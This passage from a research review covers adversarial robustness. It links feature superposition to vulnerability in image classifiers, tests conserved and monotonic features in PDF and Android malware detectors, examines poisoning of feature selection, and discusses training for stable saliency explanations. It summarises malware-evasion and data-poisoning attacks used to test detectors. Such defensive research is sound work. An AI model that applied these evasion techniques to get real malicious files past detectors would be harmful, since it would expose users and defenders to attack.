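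How much the attacker gains depends on the norm. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, changing the target directly would shift it by only 0.05, a tenth of the shift from the 100 small changes. Under an ℓ2 budget, the 100 small changes have a combined length of 0.5, and a direct change of that length would also shift the target by 0.5. The best mixture of the two shifts it by about 0.71. Real attackers change pixels and can't set each feature separately, but they can exploit the overlaps in every layer, and the errors build up from one layer to the next.

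### Changing superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of features into a narrower layer and are trained to reproduce it. Without superposition, the output for feature 1 depends only on the input for feature 1, but with superposition it also depends slightly on the other inputs. When attacks could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition is the best solution to this task even with unlimited data. The researchers were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

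Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the argument using 30 toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They measured superposition as the number of features stored per dimension, and controlled it by changing how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had used. Vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, probably because interference within a pair is negative and the network sets negative values to zero.

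Gorton and Lewis ran an experiment rather than only measuring a correlation, but they changed superposition indirectly, by changing the data. They argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, so the rise in vulnerability is unlikely to be a side effect of the change in data.

They also ran the test in reverse and found that adversarial training, on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

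*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* offers an explanation involving both overlap and fragile features. Its synthetic data contain 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which stand in for robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels, even at the two where ordinary training kept all 100. Having fewer features to store reduced superposition. However, the design makes this result hard to avoid. At the highest sparsity, the attack budget works out to about 0.9, while no faint feature can exceed 0.2, so the attack can overwhelm any of them.

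### Evidence from trained image networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured crowding indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activations using a few active features, and it should do this less accurately when the features are more crowded. For a given number of active features, the error was smaller in more robust networks.

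Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351. A weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

The causal evidence here is weaker than in the toy models. Adversarial training lowered the autoencoder's error, but treating lower error as a sign of less superposition is an assumption. For example, activations that vary in fewer directions might be easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point to untested confounds in this measure. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether changing it affects robustness.

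*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used another measure and got different results. It calculated an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's features. Ten equally active features count as ten, but if one dominates, the count is close to one. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this number. In small networks separating two classes, it instead as much as doubled the number. With ten classes, it cut the number by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers.

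Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features to become robust, while networks with little capacity drop them. Their feature count also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, so their finding doesn't refute Gorton and Lewis. But it removes much of the support that the ResNet-18 result gave to superposition as the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

### Predicting attacks from the arrangement of features

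Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the end of the classifier, where the class directions can be read directly from the weights without an autoencoder. They began with a synthetic task in which each input holds amounts of evidence for k classes, the correct label is the class with the most evidence, and the network has to pass everything through m numbers. If m is smaller than k, the class directions overlap. Because the labeling rule is known, they could recompute the correct label after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct label didn't.

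The network is linear, so they could calculate the best attack. To raise class t above class s within an ℓ2 budget, the attacker changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to

w_c·(w_t − w_s)

where w is a class's direction. If all the directions are at right angles, this is zero for every class except s and t. If they overlap, the attacker also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, which looks arbitrary from the outside. A standard gradient attack found almost the same perturbations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

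When each class had its own dimension, which removed the overlap, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With only two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Some of this drop may simply come from having more classes, which narrows the margin between the top two. A more specific test kept one class at right angles to the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

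#### Why attacks transfer

Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data push networks towards the same arrangement, because features that often occur together need to interfere as little as possible. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data and tried each network's adversarial examples on the others. The share of attacks that transferred was 5% when the inputs were independent, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring.

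#### Tests on image classifiers

For images, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final classification. They checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that could change each colour value by up to 2/255.

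| Dimensions for the ten classes | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under fog, blur and other corruptions | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Some of the correlation is unavoidable because, with two dimensions, the network computes all ten scores from the same two numbers, so any push from one class towards another has to change the other scores too. The pattern also appears without a deliberately narrow layer. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made an ordinary transformer use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

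The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack stays flat while clean accuracy and accuracy under corruption fall together, so a lack of capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. But accuracy under attack also stays flat when the classes no longer need to share dimensions. Removing most of the overlap at the end of the network raised it by about two percentage points. The earlier layers may still have been crowded, and undefended networks have such low accuracy under attack that overlap may not have been able to reduce it much further. Even so, the experiment shows that overlap shapes attacks on image classifiers but doesn't show that it makes them possible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

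### Crowded features or fragile data

Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how it relates to the data and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and fragile in one that doesn't. Giving a network more dimensions should therefore help if crowding causes the weakness, but should do little if the cause is that the data are full of useful but fragile patterns.

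The accounts also explain transfer differently. In the synthetic task with independent inputs, networks that learned the same task from the same kind of data mostly didn't share their weaknesses, although they should have if shared fragile patterns were enough to explain transfer. Crowding could produce perturbations like Nakkiran's, which fooled one network but not others trained on the same data. Quirks in how one network arranges its features are also a plausible source of the "adversarial bugs" described in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

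However, crowding alone does not easily explain why classifiers trained on the fixed-shift set learned to recognise real animals despite the wrong labels. If a perturbation contained only unrelated features that happened to overlap with "deer", a new network would learn little about real deer from it. Gorton and Lewis reply that perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful in their own right. The formula for the best attack partly supports them, since that attack always adds some real evidence for the target class too.

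Both accounts can be true of the same network, and the formal definitions overlap. A reading that combines a robust feature with interference from other features is itself a function of the input, and it can be useful but non-robust, like Goh's mixed features.

To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to vary fragile patterns and feature overlap independently. Researchers could train networks with enough dimensions for every feature, force the feature directions to overlap in half of the networks, and include fragile patterns in half of the training sets. The results would support the superposition account if overlap made networks vulnerable even without fragile patterns, and the data account if fragile patterns made them vulnerable even without overlap. Existing tests don't vary the two independently. Shi and colleagues note that Stevinson and colleagues removed overlap by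 changing the number of dimensions relative to the number of classes, not by rearranging the same features in a network of the same size. For real networks, Bereska and colleagues suggest measuring the robustness of architectures that limit superposition.

### Naming features does not separate them

Suppose an analyst has correctly named all the features in the earlier calculation, and the attack targets "whiskers". The attack still shifts the whiskers reading by 0.5, and an explanation based on that reading would now list whiskers among the picture's contents. The name is accurate for ordinary inputs, but naming the feature doesn't change the angles between its direction and the other 100.

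A preliminary experiment by Stevinson and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They altered 10,000 images so that a large vision transformer misclassified all of them. They then passed the activations of one layer at a time through a sparse autoencoder, so that later layers received only what it could rebuild from its separate features. This raised accuracy on the attacked images from zero to 1% or 2% at three of the four layers they tested. At the last layer, it raised accuracy to 11%, but accuracy on the unattacked images fell by 14 percentage points. The attack was not designed to get past the autoencoder, and one that was would probably reduce these gains.

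## Malware detectors restricted to features an attacker cannot remove

An attacker can change a malicious file as much as they like, whereas changes to a photograph must be small, because nobody will look at the file's bytes. But the file must still do its damage, so some of its properties may be impossible to remove, which would make them stable features in a practical sense. Researchers can test a property by removing it, running the file and checking whether the attack still works.

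### Conserved features in PDF files

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tried this on PDF documents, which can carry scripts that run when someone opens the document. A PDF consists of objects, such as pages and scripts, that refer to one another. The chain of references from the root of the document to an object is called the object's structural path. For example, /OpenAction/JS is the path to a script that runs on opening.

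They call a feature conserved if changing it alone breaks the file's malicious behaviour. To find such features, they opened altered copies of malicious PDFs in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors for signs of an attack. They first deleted one object at a time. If the sandbox still detected an attack, the object's path wasn't conserved. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless PDF and kept its path only if this also stopped the attack. Results differed between files, so they combined them, dropping a path if the files that didn't need it outnumbered those that did by at least three to one.

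This left 8 of the 6,087 structural paths used by the detector SL2013. Four involve JavaScript, and the others include /Pages, which is also common in harmless documents. Hidost, the successor to SL2013, has 7 conserved features out of 961. A version of PDFRate, a detector based on a document's keywords and metadata, has 4 out of 135.

Statistics on the training data would not have singled out the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to select eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the method had to select 510 to include all eight conserved features. Features that predict malware well often reflect an attacker's laziness, such as leaving out the document's author, and the attacker can easily change them. A feature's usefulness as Ilyas and colleagues define it, meaning its agreement with the label on ordinary data, is therefore a poor guide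 to whether an attacker can change it.

A classifier using only the eight conserved features resisted every attempt by EvadeML, the study's main attack, but it was not a good detector. When it was set to wrongly flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones. A classifier that checked only for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false alarm rate.

### Retraining with conserved features held fixed

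The conserved features were more useful as a constraint on adversarial training. Tong and colleagues hardened each detector by repeatedly attacking it and retraining it with the resulting examples added to the training data. They compared three attacks.

EvadeML works on real PDFs. It inserts, deletes and swaps objects at random, and favours versions that look less malicious to the detector and still work in the sandbox. The second attack is abstract. It changes the list of feature values directly, without producing a file, and looks for a list x that minimises

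f(x) + λ·‖x − x₀‖²

where x₀ is the list for the original malicious file, f is the detector's score for how malicious a file looks, and λ sets the price of each change. The third attack is the same except that the conserved features must keep their original values.

If the conserved features are not held fixed, the abstract attack can delete the script that makes a file dangerous, and the altered example still keeps its malicious label. A detector trained on such examples learns to flag feature lists that may describe harmless documents. This probably explains why holding the conserved features fixed also improved performance on ordinary files.

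The table shows how often EvadeML failed to get a working malicious file past each detector in tests on 100 files that Tong and colleagues held out.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on the abstract attack | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
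| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

The detectors in the two PDFRate rows use the same 135 features. Recording only whether each feature was present, not its value, stopped EvadeML completely. So how a detector encodes its features can matter as much as which features it uses.

### Attacks the detectors had not trained on

Retraining on EvadeML did well in the table partly because EvadeML was also the test. Tong and colleagues therefore tried five other attacks.

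MalGAN uses a neural network to choose harmless-looking features to add to a malicious file. The detectors that could withstand EvadeML dropped to 0% robustness against MalGAN in most cases, while the detectors retrained with conserved features held fixed stayed at 100% in all three cases tested. Tong and colleagues ran MalGAN on feature lists and did not build the files, but adding objects to a PDF is not difficult.

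Mimicry makes a malicious PDF resemble a chosen harmless one. A stronger version got past the numerical PDFRate detector most of the time when the detector had been retrained on EvadeML, but rarely did when it had been retrained on the abstract attack.

Reverse mimicry starts from a harmless PDF and inserts a malicious script, keeping the structure as close to the original as possible. It defeated most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML, and it also got a substantial share of files past the classifiers that used only conserved features. SL2013 and Hidost record only common structural paths, and the attack places its JavaScript on other paths. The attack still needs the script, but no feature registers it, so a detector can miss malicious behaviour that an attacker cannot remove.

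Tong and colleagues exploited a similar gap in PDFRate with a custom attack that rewrote important keywords in an alternative encoding, which the PDF format allows but PDFRate's feature extractor did not decode. The classifier that used only conserved features fell to 0%.

Retraining with the conserved features held fixed still gave 98% robustness against the custom attack, even though the attack had hidden those features. Retraining on the abstract attack without fixing any features gave 100%. The protection here must have come from the other features and from training on many kinds of simulated evasion. Fixing the conserved features clearly helped SL2013 and Hidost, but Tong and colleagues suggest that such features may be only part of the solution.

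Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, object that the approach still relies on fragile features and sacrifices too much accuracy. They put its false positive rate at 4.96%, or about 50 false alarms per 1,000 harmless documents. They add that malicious PDFs are often malformed, which can prevent software from reading their structure and leave the detector with no features. Their own detector repairs such files, uses a language model to turn each object into a list of numbers, and classifies the whole network of references between objects. Its false positive rate was 0.07%, and the strongest attack that produced working files never evaded it. Its accuracy was 99.93% on the standard collection, from which Tong and colleagues also drew their files, but 96.62% on a newer and more varied one. Its features are learned numbers that don't correspond to anything a person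 could name, so interpretability contributes little to its robustness.

### Why added content cannot lower a monotonic score

Most malware attacks add material to a file, because removing material risks breaking it. This suggests a defence that works even if an attacker can change every feature, as long as the changes can go in only one direction and never make the file look safer.

Suppose a detector flags any file that scores above 1. A hidden script adds 2 to the score, and each of several ordinary-looking items subtracts 0.3. An attacker can add five such items to lower the score from 2 to 0.5 and get the file through. A monotonic detector has no negative weights, so adding ordinary items can never bring the score below 2. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to logs of what a program does as it runs.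 Each new line in the log could raise the estimated probability that the program was malicious, but never lower it.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the general argument. Let φ(P) be the list of features for a program P, and let P′ be any program an attacker can make from it. If the allowed changes never lower a feature, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every entry. If the classifier f is also monotonic, then

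f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′))

so a program above the threshold stays above it. The size of the change doesn't matter, whereas the norm budgets used for images limit exactly that.

This guarantee requires both conditions. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes the proportion of each character in a file's readable text. An attacker can lower any of these proportions without deleting anything, by adding text made of other characters. Gimenez and colleagues therefore hand-picked 40 features that are hard to lower automatically, such as the number of sections in a program and the number of functions it imports.

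They also proved a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features. But the proof constructs the transformation from a detector that is already robust, so it doesn't show how to find a robust detector.

#### A learned layer that drops fragile features

ERDALT, the second design in the paper, tries to learn the transformation from examples of attacks. For each attack, it subtracts the features before the change from those after it to get a difference δ. A first layer L, which only computes weighted sums, learns to give non-negative outputs for all these differences, and a monotonic network then classifies L's output. The effects of successive changes on L's output add up, and since none is negative, the total can't be either.

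For example, an attacker might replace calls to a Windows function named CreateFile with calls to the equivalent CreateFileEx. This lowers the count of CreateFile calls, so that count is fragile, but it raises the count of CreateFileEx calls by the same amount. The sum of the two counts does not change, so L can keep the sum and discard the separate counts. L drops features that cannot be combined with others into a stable feature.

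Gimenez and colleagues prove that ERDALT is robust if training covers every possible δ. In practice they trained it on 1,033 adversarial examples, so they call it only empirically robust. They ran eight attacks against each detector, using 200 malicious programs that the detector had correctly identified. The table gives the share of these programs that the detector still caught under all eight attacks. It also gives the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

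| Features | Classifier | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
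| EMBER, without features that the example attacks lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

Choosing features by hand accounts for nearly all of the gain in robustness. The monotonic constraint adds one percentage point and a proof, but lowers AUC by 16 points. One likely reason for the large drop is that many of the 40 features count ordinary things, and a monotonic model cannot treat a low count as a sign of malware. On EMBER, where the features don't meet the first condition, the constraint did not help.

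ERDALT recovers most of the accuracy, but a simpler method had a higher AUC and stopped every attack. It drops every feature that an example attack had lowered and trains an ordinary random forest on the rest. This method comes with no guarantee, and its result depends on the example attacks resembling those in the test. Adding adversarial training let ERDALT stop every attack too, but lowered its AUC to 85.5%.

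The guarantee for the hand-chosen features is also limited, because it assumes an attacker without the malware's source code, which malware writers have. They can remove imported functions or restructure the program. Deletion is also a problem for monotonic PDF detectors. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic models did best when attackers could only insert material, but networks trained against both insertion and deletion were more robust to unrestricted attacks. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2020 survey by Li, Li and colleagues, finds that effective defences often require knowing which changes an attacker can make.

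#### A cheaper monotonic detector

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduced the drawbacks of monotonicity with MalSets, a malware detector for Android apps. A text encoder turns each feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, into a list of numbers, and a small network processes each list separately. For each position in the lists, the model keeps only the largest value across all features. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so only the final step, which weighs the maxima, has to be monotonic.

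The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated every month, and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, about a tenth of which were malicious. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. An attacker with full knowledge of the model evaded one existing non-monotonic detector 64.4% of the time and each of the others at least 95.7% of the time. None of the five attacks tested evaded a monotonic detector.

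F1 measures a detector's accuracy by combining the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of malware it catches, and a perfect score is 100. Making every weight non-negative cut the F1 of a standard neural network from 37.5 to 13.1, and making boosted trees monotonic cut theirs from 38.1 to 23.9. MalSets scored 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the monotonic final step.

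Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotonic detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses the usual list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses every feature string. MalSets can use every string because its encoder also accepts strings that did not exist at training time.

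Whether the guarantee is worth the loss in F1 depends on how common attacks are. When the attacker modified every malicious app and the modified apps also entered the monthly updates, the non-monotonic version of MalSets learned to catch many of them. Its F1 was 36.7, or 30.3 if the attacker also tried to keep the modified apps from being picked for labelling, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. MalSets therefore scored about 2 to 8 points higher than the non-monotonic version under constant attack, but about 10 points lower when nobody was attacking.

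### Poisoning the choice of features

All of these tests concern attacks on a finished detector. If designers choose a detector's features using training data, an attacker who can add to that data may influence the choice. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) measured how easily an attacker can do this in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*

They represented each PDF by its counts of 114 keywords and trained on 300 files at a time. They tested three methods that fit a weighted sum of these counts while penalising large weights. LASSO penalises the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and leaves few features. Ridge regression penalises their squares, which tends to spread weight over many features. The elastic net combines both penalties. The attacker added files designed to increase the detector's error as much as possible.

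To compare the features chosen before and after poisoning, Xiao and colleagues took the k features with the largest weights each time and calculated

(r·d − k²) / (k·(d − k))

where d is the total number of features and r is the number that appear in both lists. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. With 30 features out of 114, chance alone gives about 8 in common.

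For LASSO, the index fell almost to zero when less than 5% of the training files were poisoned, or about 15 files added to the original 300. The selected keywords then overlapped with the original selection little more than a random draw would. At 20% poisoning, or 75 added files, the classification error had risen from 2% to 20%. Copying random training files and reversing their labels did much less damage. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had a separate sample of similar files instead of the real training data.

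The elastic net was nearly as unstable as LASSO, while ridge regression was somewhat more stable. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because ridge regression spreads weight more evenly, so each training file has less influence on the ranking. In this experiment, the easiest methods to corrupt were those that produce short feature lists, which people often prefer because they make decisions easier to interpret. The experiment used small training sets and linear models, and the same few files would probably matter less among millions.

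#### Choosing features by domain knowledge

Choosing features by hand from domain knowledge avoids this attack. No training file could change the 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues chose this way. The sandbox test of Tong and colleagues is also hard to corrupt one file at a time, because adding other files doesn't change whether a given PDF works without its script. Their pooled list is less secure, because an attacker could get a path dropped by supplying enough malicious files that work without it. ERDALT is more exposed, because it uses examples of attacks to learn which features are fragile.

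Even with a fixed list of features, the detector learns their weights from data. If harmless training files contain a suspicious feature, the detector learns to give that feature less weight. A monotonic constraint keeps the weight from becoming negative but allows it to fall to zero, where the feature no longer helps detect malware. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning, and that adding malicious features to harmless training apps could work against MalSets. Attackers can also target the labels, as in the label-spoofing attacks on Android malware detectors studied in *Trust Under Siege* (2025). Choosing features carefully offers no defence if the labels are wrong. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Gimenez and colleagues tested their detectors on poisoned training data.

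## Training classifiers to have stable explanations

Designers can choose hard-to-change features by hand for files, whose features have names, but not for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. They can instead let the classifier learn its own features and train it so that explanations of its decisions are clear and stable. If the explanation for "cat" points to the ears and whiskers both before and after someone tampers with the picture, the classifier is presumably using them. Robust classifiers tend to have clearer explanations than ordinary ones, but that doesn't mean training for clear explanations makes a classifier robust. Several groups have tested whether it does.

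### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

An attribution gives each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to a classifier's decision. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which a class's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. A picture of these rates is called a saliency map.

LIME needs only the classifier's answers. It hides different parts of the input, records the score for each altered copy z, and fits a weighted sum to the scores:

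g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

Copies close to the original count most in the fit. The size of β₁ is then the importance of part 1.

SHAP adds features to a baseline one at a time and measures how much each changes the prediction. A feature's attribution is the average of these changes over all possible orders. If the baseline probability of phishing is 0.2 and the prediction for a web page is 0.9, the attributions of the page's features add up to 0.7.

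*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) points out that many attacks use the raw input gradient to decide how to change each pixel. A noisy saliency map may therefore accurately depict a fragile model. Like Ilyas and colleagues, Ross and Doshi-Velez warn against tools that clean up such maps.

### Robust classifiers have clearer gradients

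Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers follow the visible parts of objects, while those of ordinary classifiers look like noise. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same effect in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing instead of adversarial training. Randomized smoothing combines a classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an input.

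*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared saliency maps with the edges in ImageNet pictures. The correlation was −0.45 for an ordinary transformer and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary model was most sensitive in the flat regions of a picture, which have little visible detail.

Some of this clarity comes from the norm used in training. Take a linear classifier with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which are also its input gradient. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change its score by

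ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

so adversarial training penalises the absolute values of the weights, as LASSO does, and favours weights of exactly zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a related result for two-layer networks under a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit of unlimited data and a vanishing budget. They also found sparser gradients in standard ResNets trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Training against ℓ2 attacks did not make the gradients sparser. A sparse map is therefore weak evidence that a network sees what people see. It may not be stable either: *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes the maps of adversarially trained models as sharper but sometimes brittle.

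### Penalising large gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the reverse direction on small images of digits and letters. They trained networks to minimise

L(x, y) + λ·‖∇L(x, y)‖²

where L is the usual loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other models, but they remained vulnerable to attackers who knew their weights.

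Networks trained with the penalty had smoother-looking gradients, and their mistakes made more sense to people. In a pilot study with 11 participants, 16.4% of the adversarial examples for the penalised network looked most like the attacker's chosen digit, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. The difference was smaller on photographs of house numbers, at 46.3% compared with 40.0%. The pilot did not include an adversarially trained network, so we can't tell from it whether the penalty leads to more sensible mistakes than adversarial training does.

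According to *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), earlier evidence for such penalties was mixed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later came much closer to the robustness of adversarial training by penalising the sum of the absolute gradients in a transformer trained on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, its robust accuracy was 51.58%, against 56.12% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was similar, and the method used about 60% as much computation.

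They blame many of the earlier failures on ReLU, a common network component that sets negative values to zero. Its slope jumps at zero, which makes the gradient hard to reduce by training. A penalised ResNet-50 with ReLU had 6.82% robust accuracy. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised this to 30.00%, close to the 32.64% that adversarial training gave the same network.

However, a gradient penalty is a poor test of whether explanations matter. For small changes, an ℓ∞ attacker can raise the loss by at most about ε·‖∇L‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. The penalty reduces this quantity directly, so it amounts to adversarial training that uses a formula instead of searching for the worst perturbation. The clearer gradients may be a by-product.

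### Training gradients to look like pictures

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran a better test by training the direction of the gradients and not their size. For every image and every class c, they chose a direction g_c that should make the image look more like that class. They then added to the loss, for each class, a penalty of

1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c)

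where f_c is the score for class c. The penalty is zero when the gradient and the chosen direction match. The networks never trained on perturbed images.

In the simplest version, g_c pointed from the current image towards an arbitrary training image of class c. The best version computed g_c from the difference between how a diffusion model would denoise an image with and without the class label. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

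| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Shaping the gradients made the networks robust here, and stronger alignment made them more so. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the aligned network reached 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. But the adversarially trained networks in this comparison were small, and on CIFAR-10 their robust accuracy was well below the average in Bunzel's review.

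It is less clear that the gradients helped because people could recognise something in them. Aligning gradients with directions such as the one towards a single arbitrary picture of a frog raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from zero to 46.63%, even though that direction is a poor description of what makes something a frog.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an even less informative target, a map of the edges in each picture. The map is the same for every class, so it doesn't show what separates a cat from a dog. Robust accuracy on ImageNet still rose from zero to 35.02%. The network's saliency maps followed the edges slightly more closely than those of the adversarially trained network, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56, but its robust accuracy was 21 points lower. Evidently, a network can have clearer saliency maps than another, at least by this measure, and be much less robust.

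Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the result as significant evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. Both kinds of target may instead work because they replace a noisy gradient with an orderly one, and an orderly target that meant nothing to people might work as well. Training towards such a target would test this.

### Keeping the explanation the same under attack

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, penalised changes in the explanation. They used class activation maps, which give each region of a picture a share of the score for a class. The shares add up to the score, apart from a fixed scaling.

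Earlier studies had found that an attacker could fool a classifier and leave its explanation almost unchanged. Boopathy and colleagues argue that those studies compared the maps for only one class. Let x be the original image and x′ the attacked one, y the true class and y′ the attacker's class, and I(x, c) the map for class c. They measure the change in both maps:

D = ½·( ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁ )

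where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in all the entries. Suppose a picture of a monkey scores 8 for "monkey" and 5 for "fish". To succeed, an attack has to close the gap of 3 by lowering one score, raising the other, or both. Since the entries of each map add up to its score, they must also change by at least 3 in total, so D is at least 1.5. In general, D for a successful attack is at least half the original gap between the scores, however large the attack budget.

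The guarantee fails if it covers only the map for "monkey", because the attacker can leave that map unchanged and raise the score for "fish" above 8. The guarantee also depends on the norm. A change of 3 spread evenly over 64 entries has a size of 3 under the ℓ1 norm but only 0.375 under the ℓ2 norm, so an attacker could keep the ℓ2 size small while changing the score a lot by spreading the change over many entries.

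For training, Boopathy and colleagues minimise

L(x, y) + γ·D̃

where L is the ordinary loss on the clean image and γ is 0.01. D̃ is a version of D for a defender who doesn't know which class an attacker will choose. It includes the maps of all the wrong classes, weighted by how probable the network finds each of them on the perturbed image. One method, Int, searches for the perturbation within the budget that changes the maps most. The other, Int2, uses the perturbation that raises the classification loss most, as adversarial training does, but penalises the change in the maps. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 200-step gradient attack.

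| Training | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
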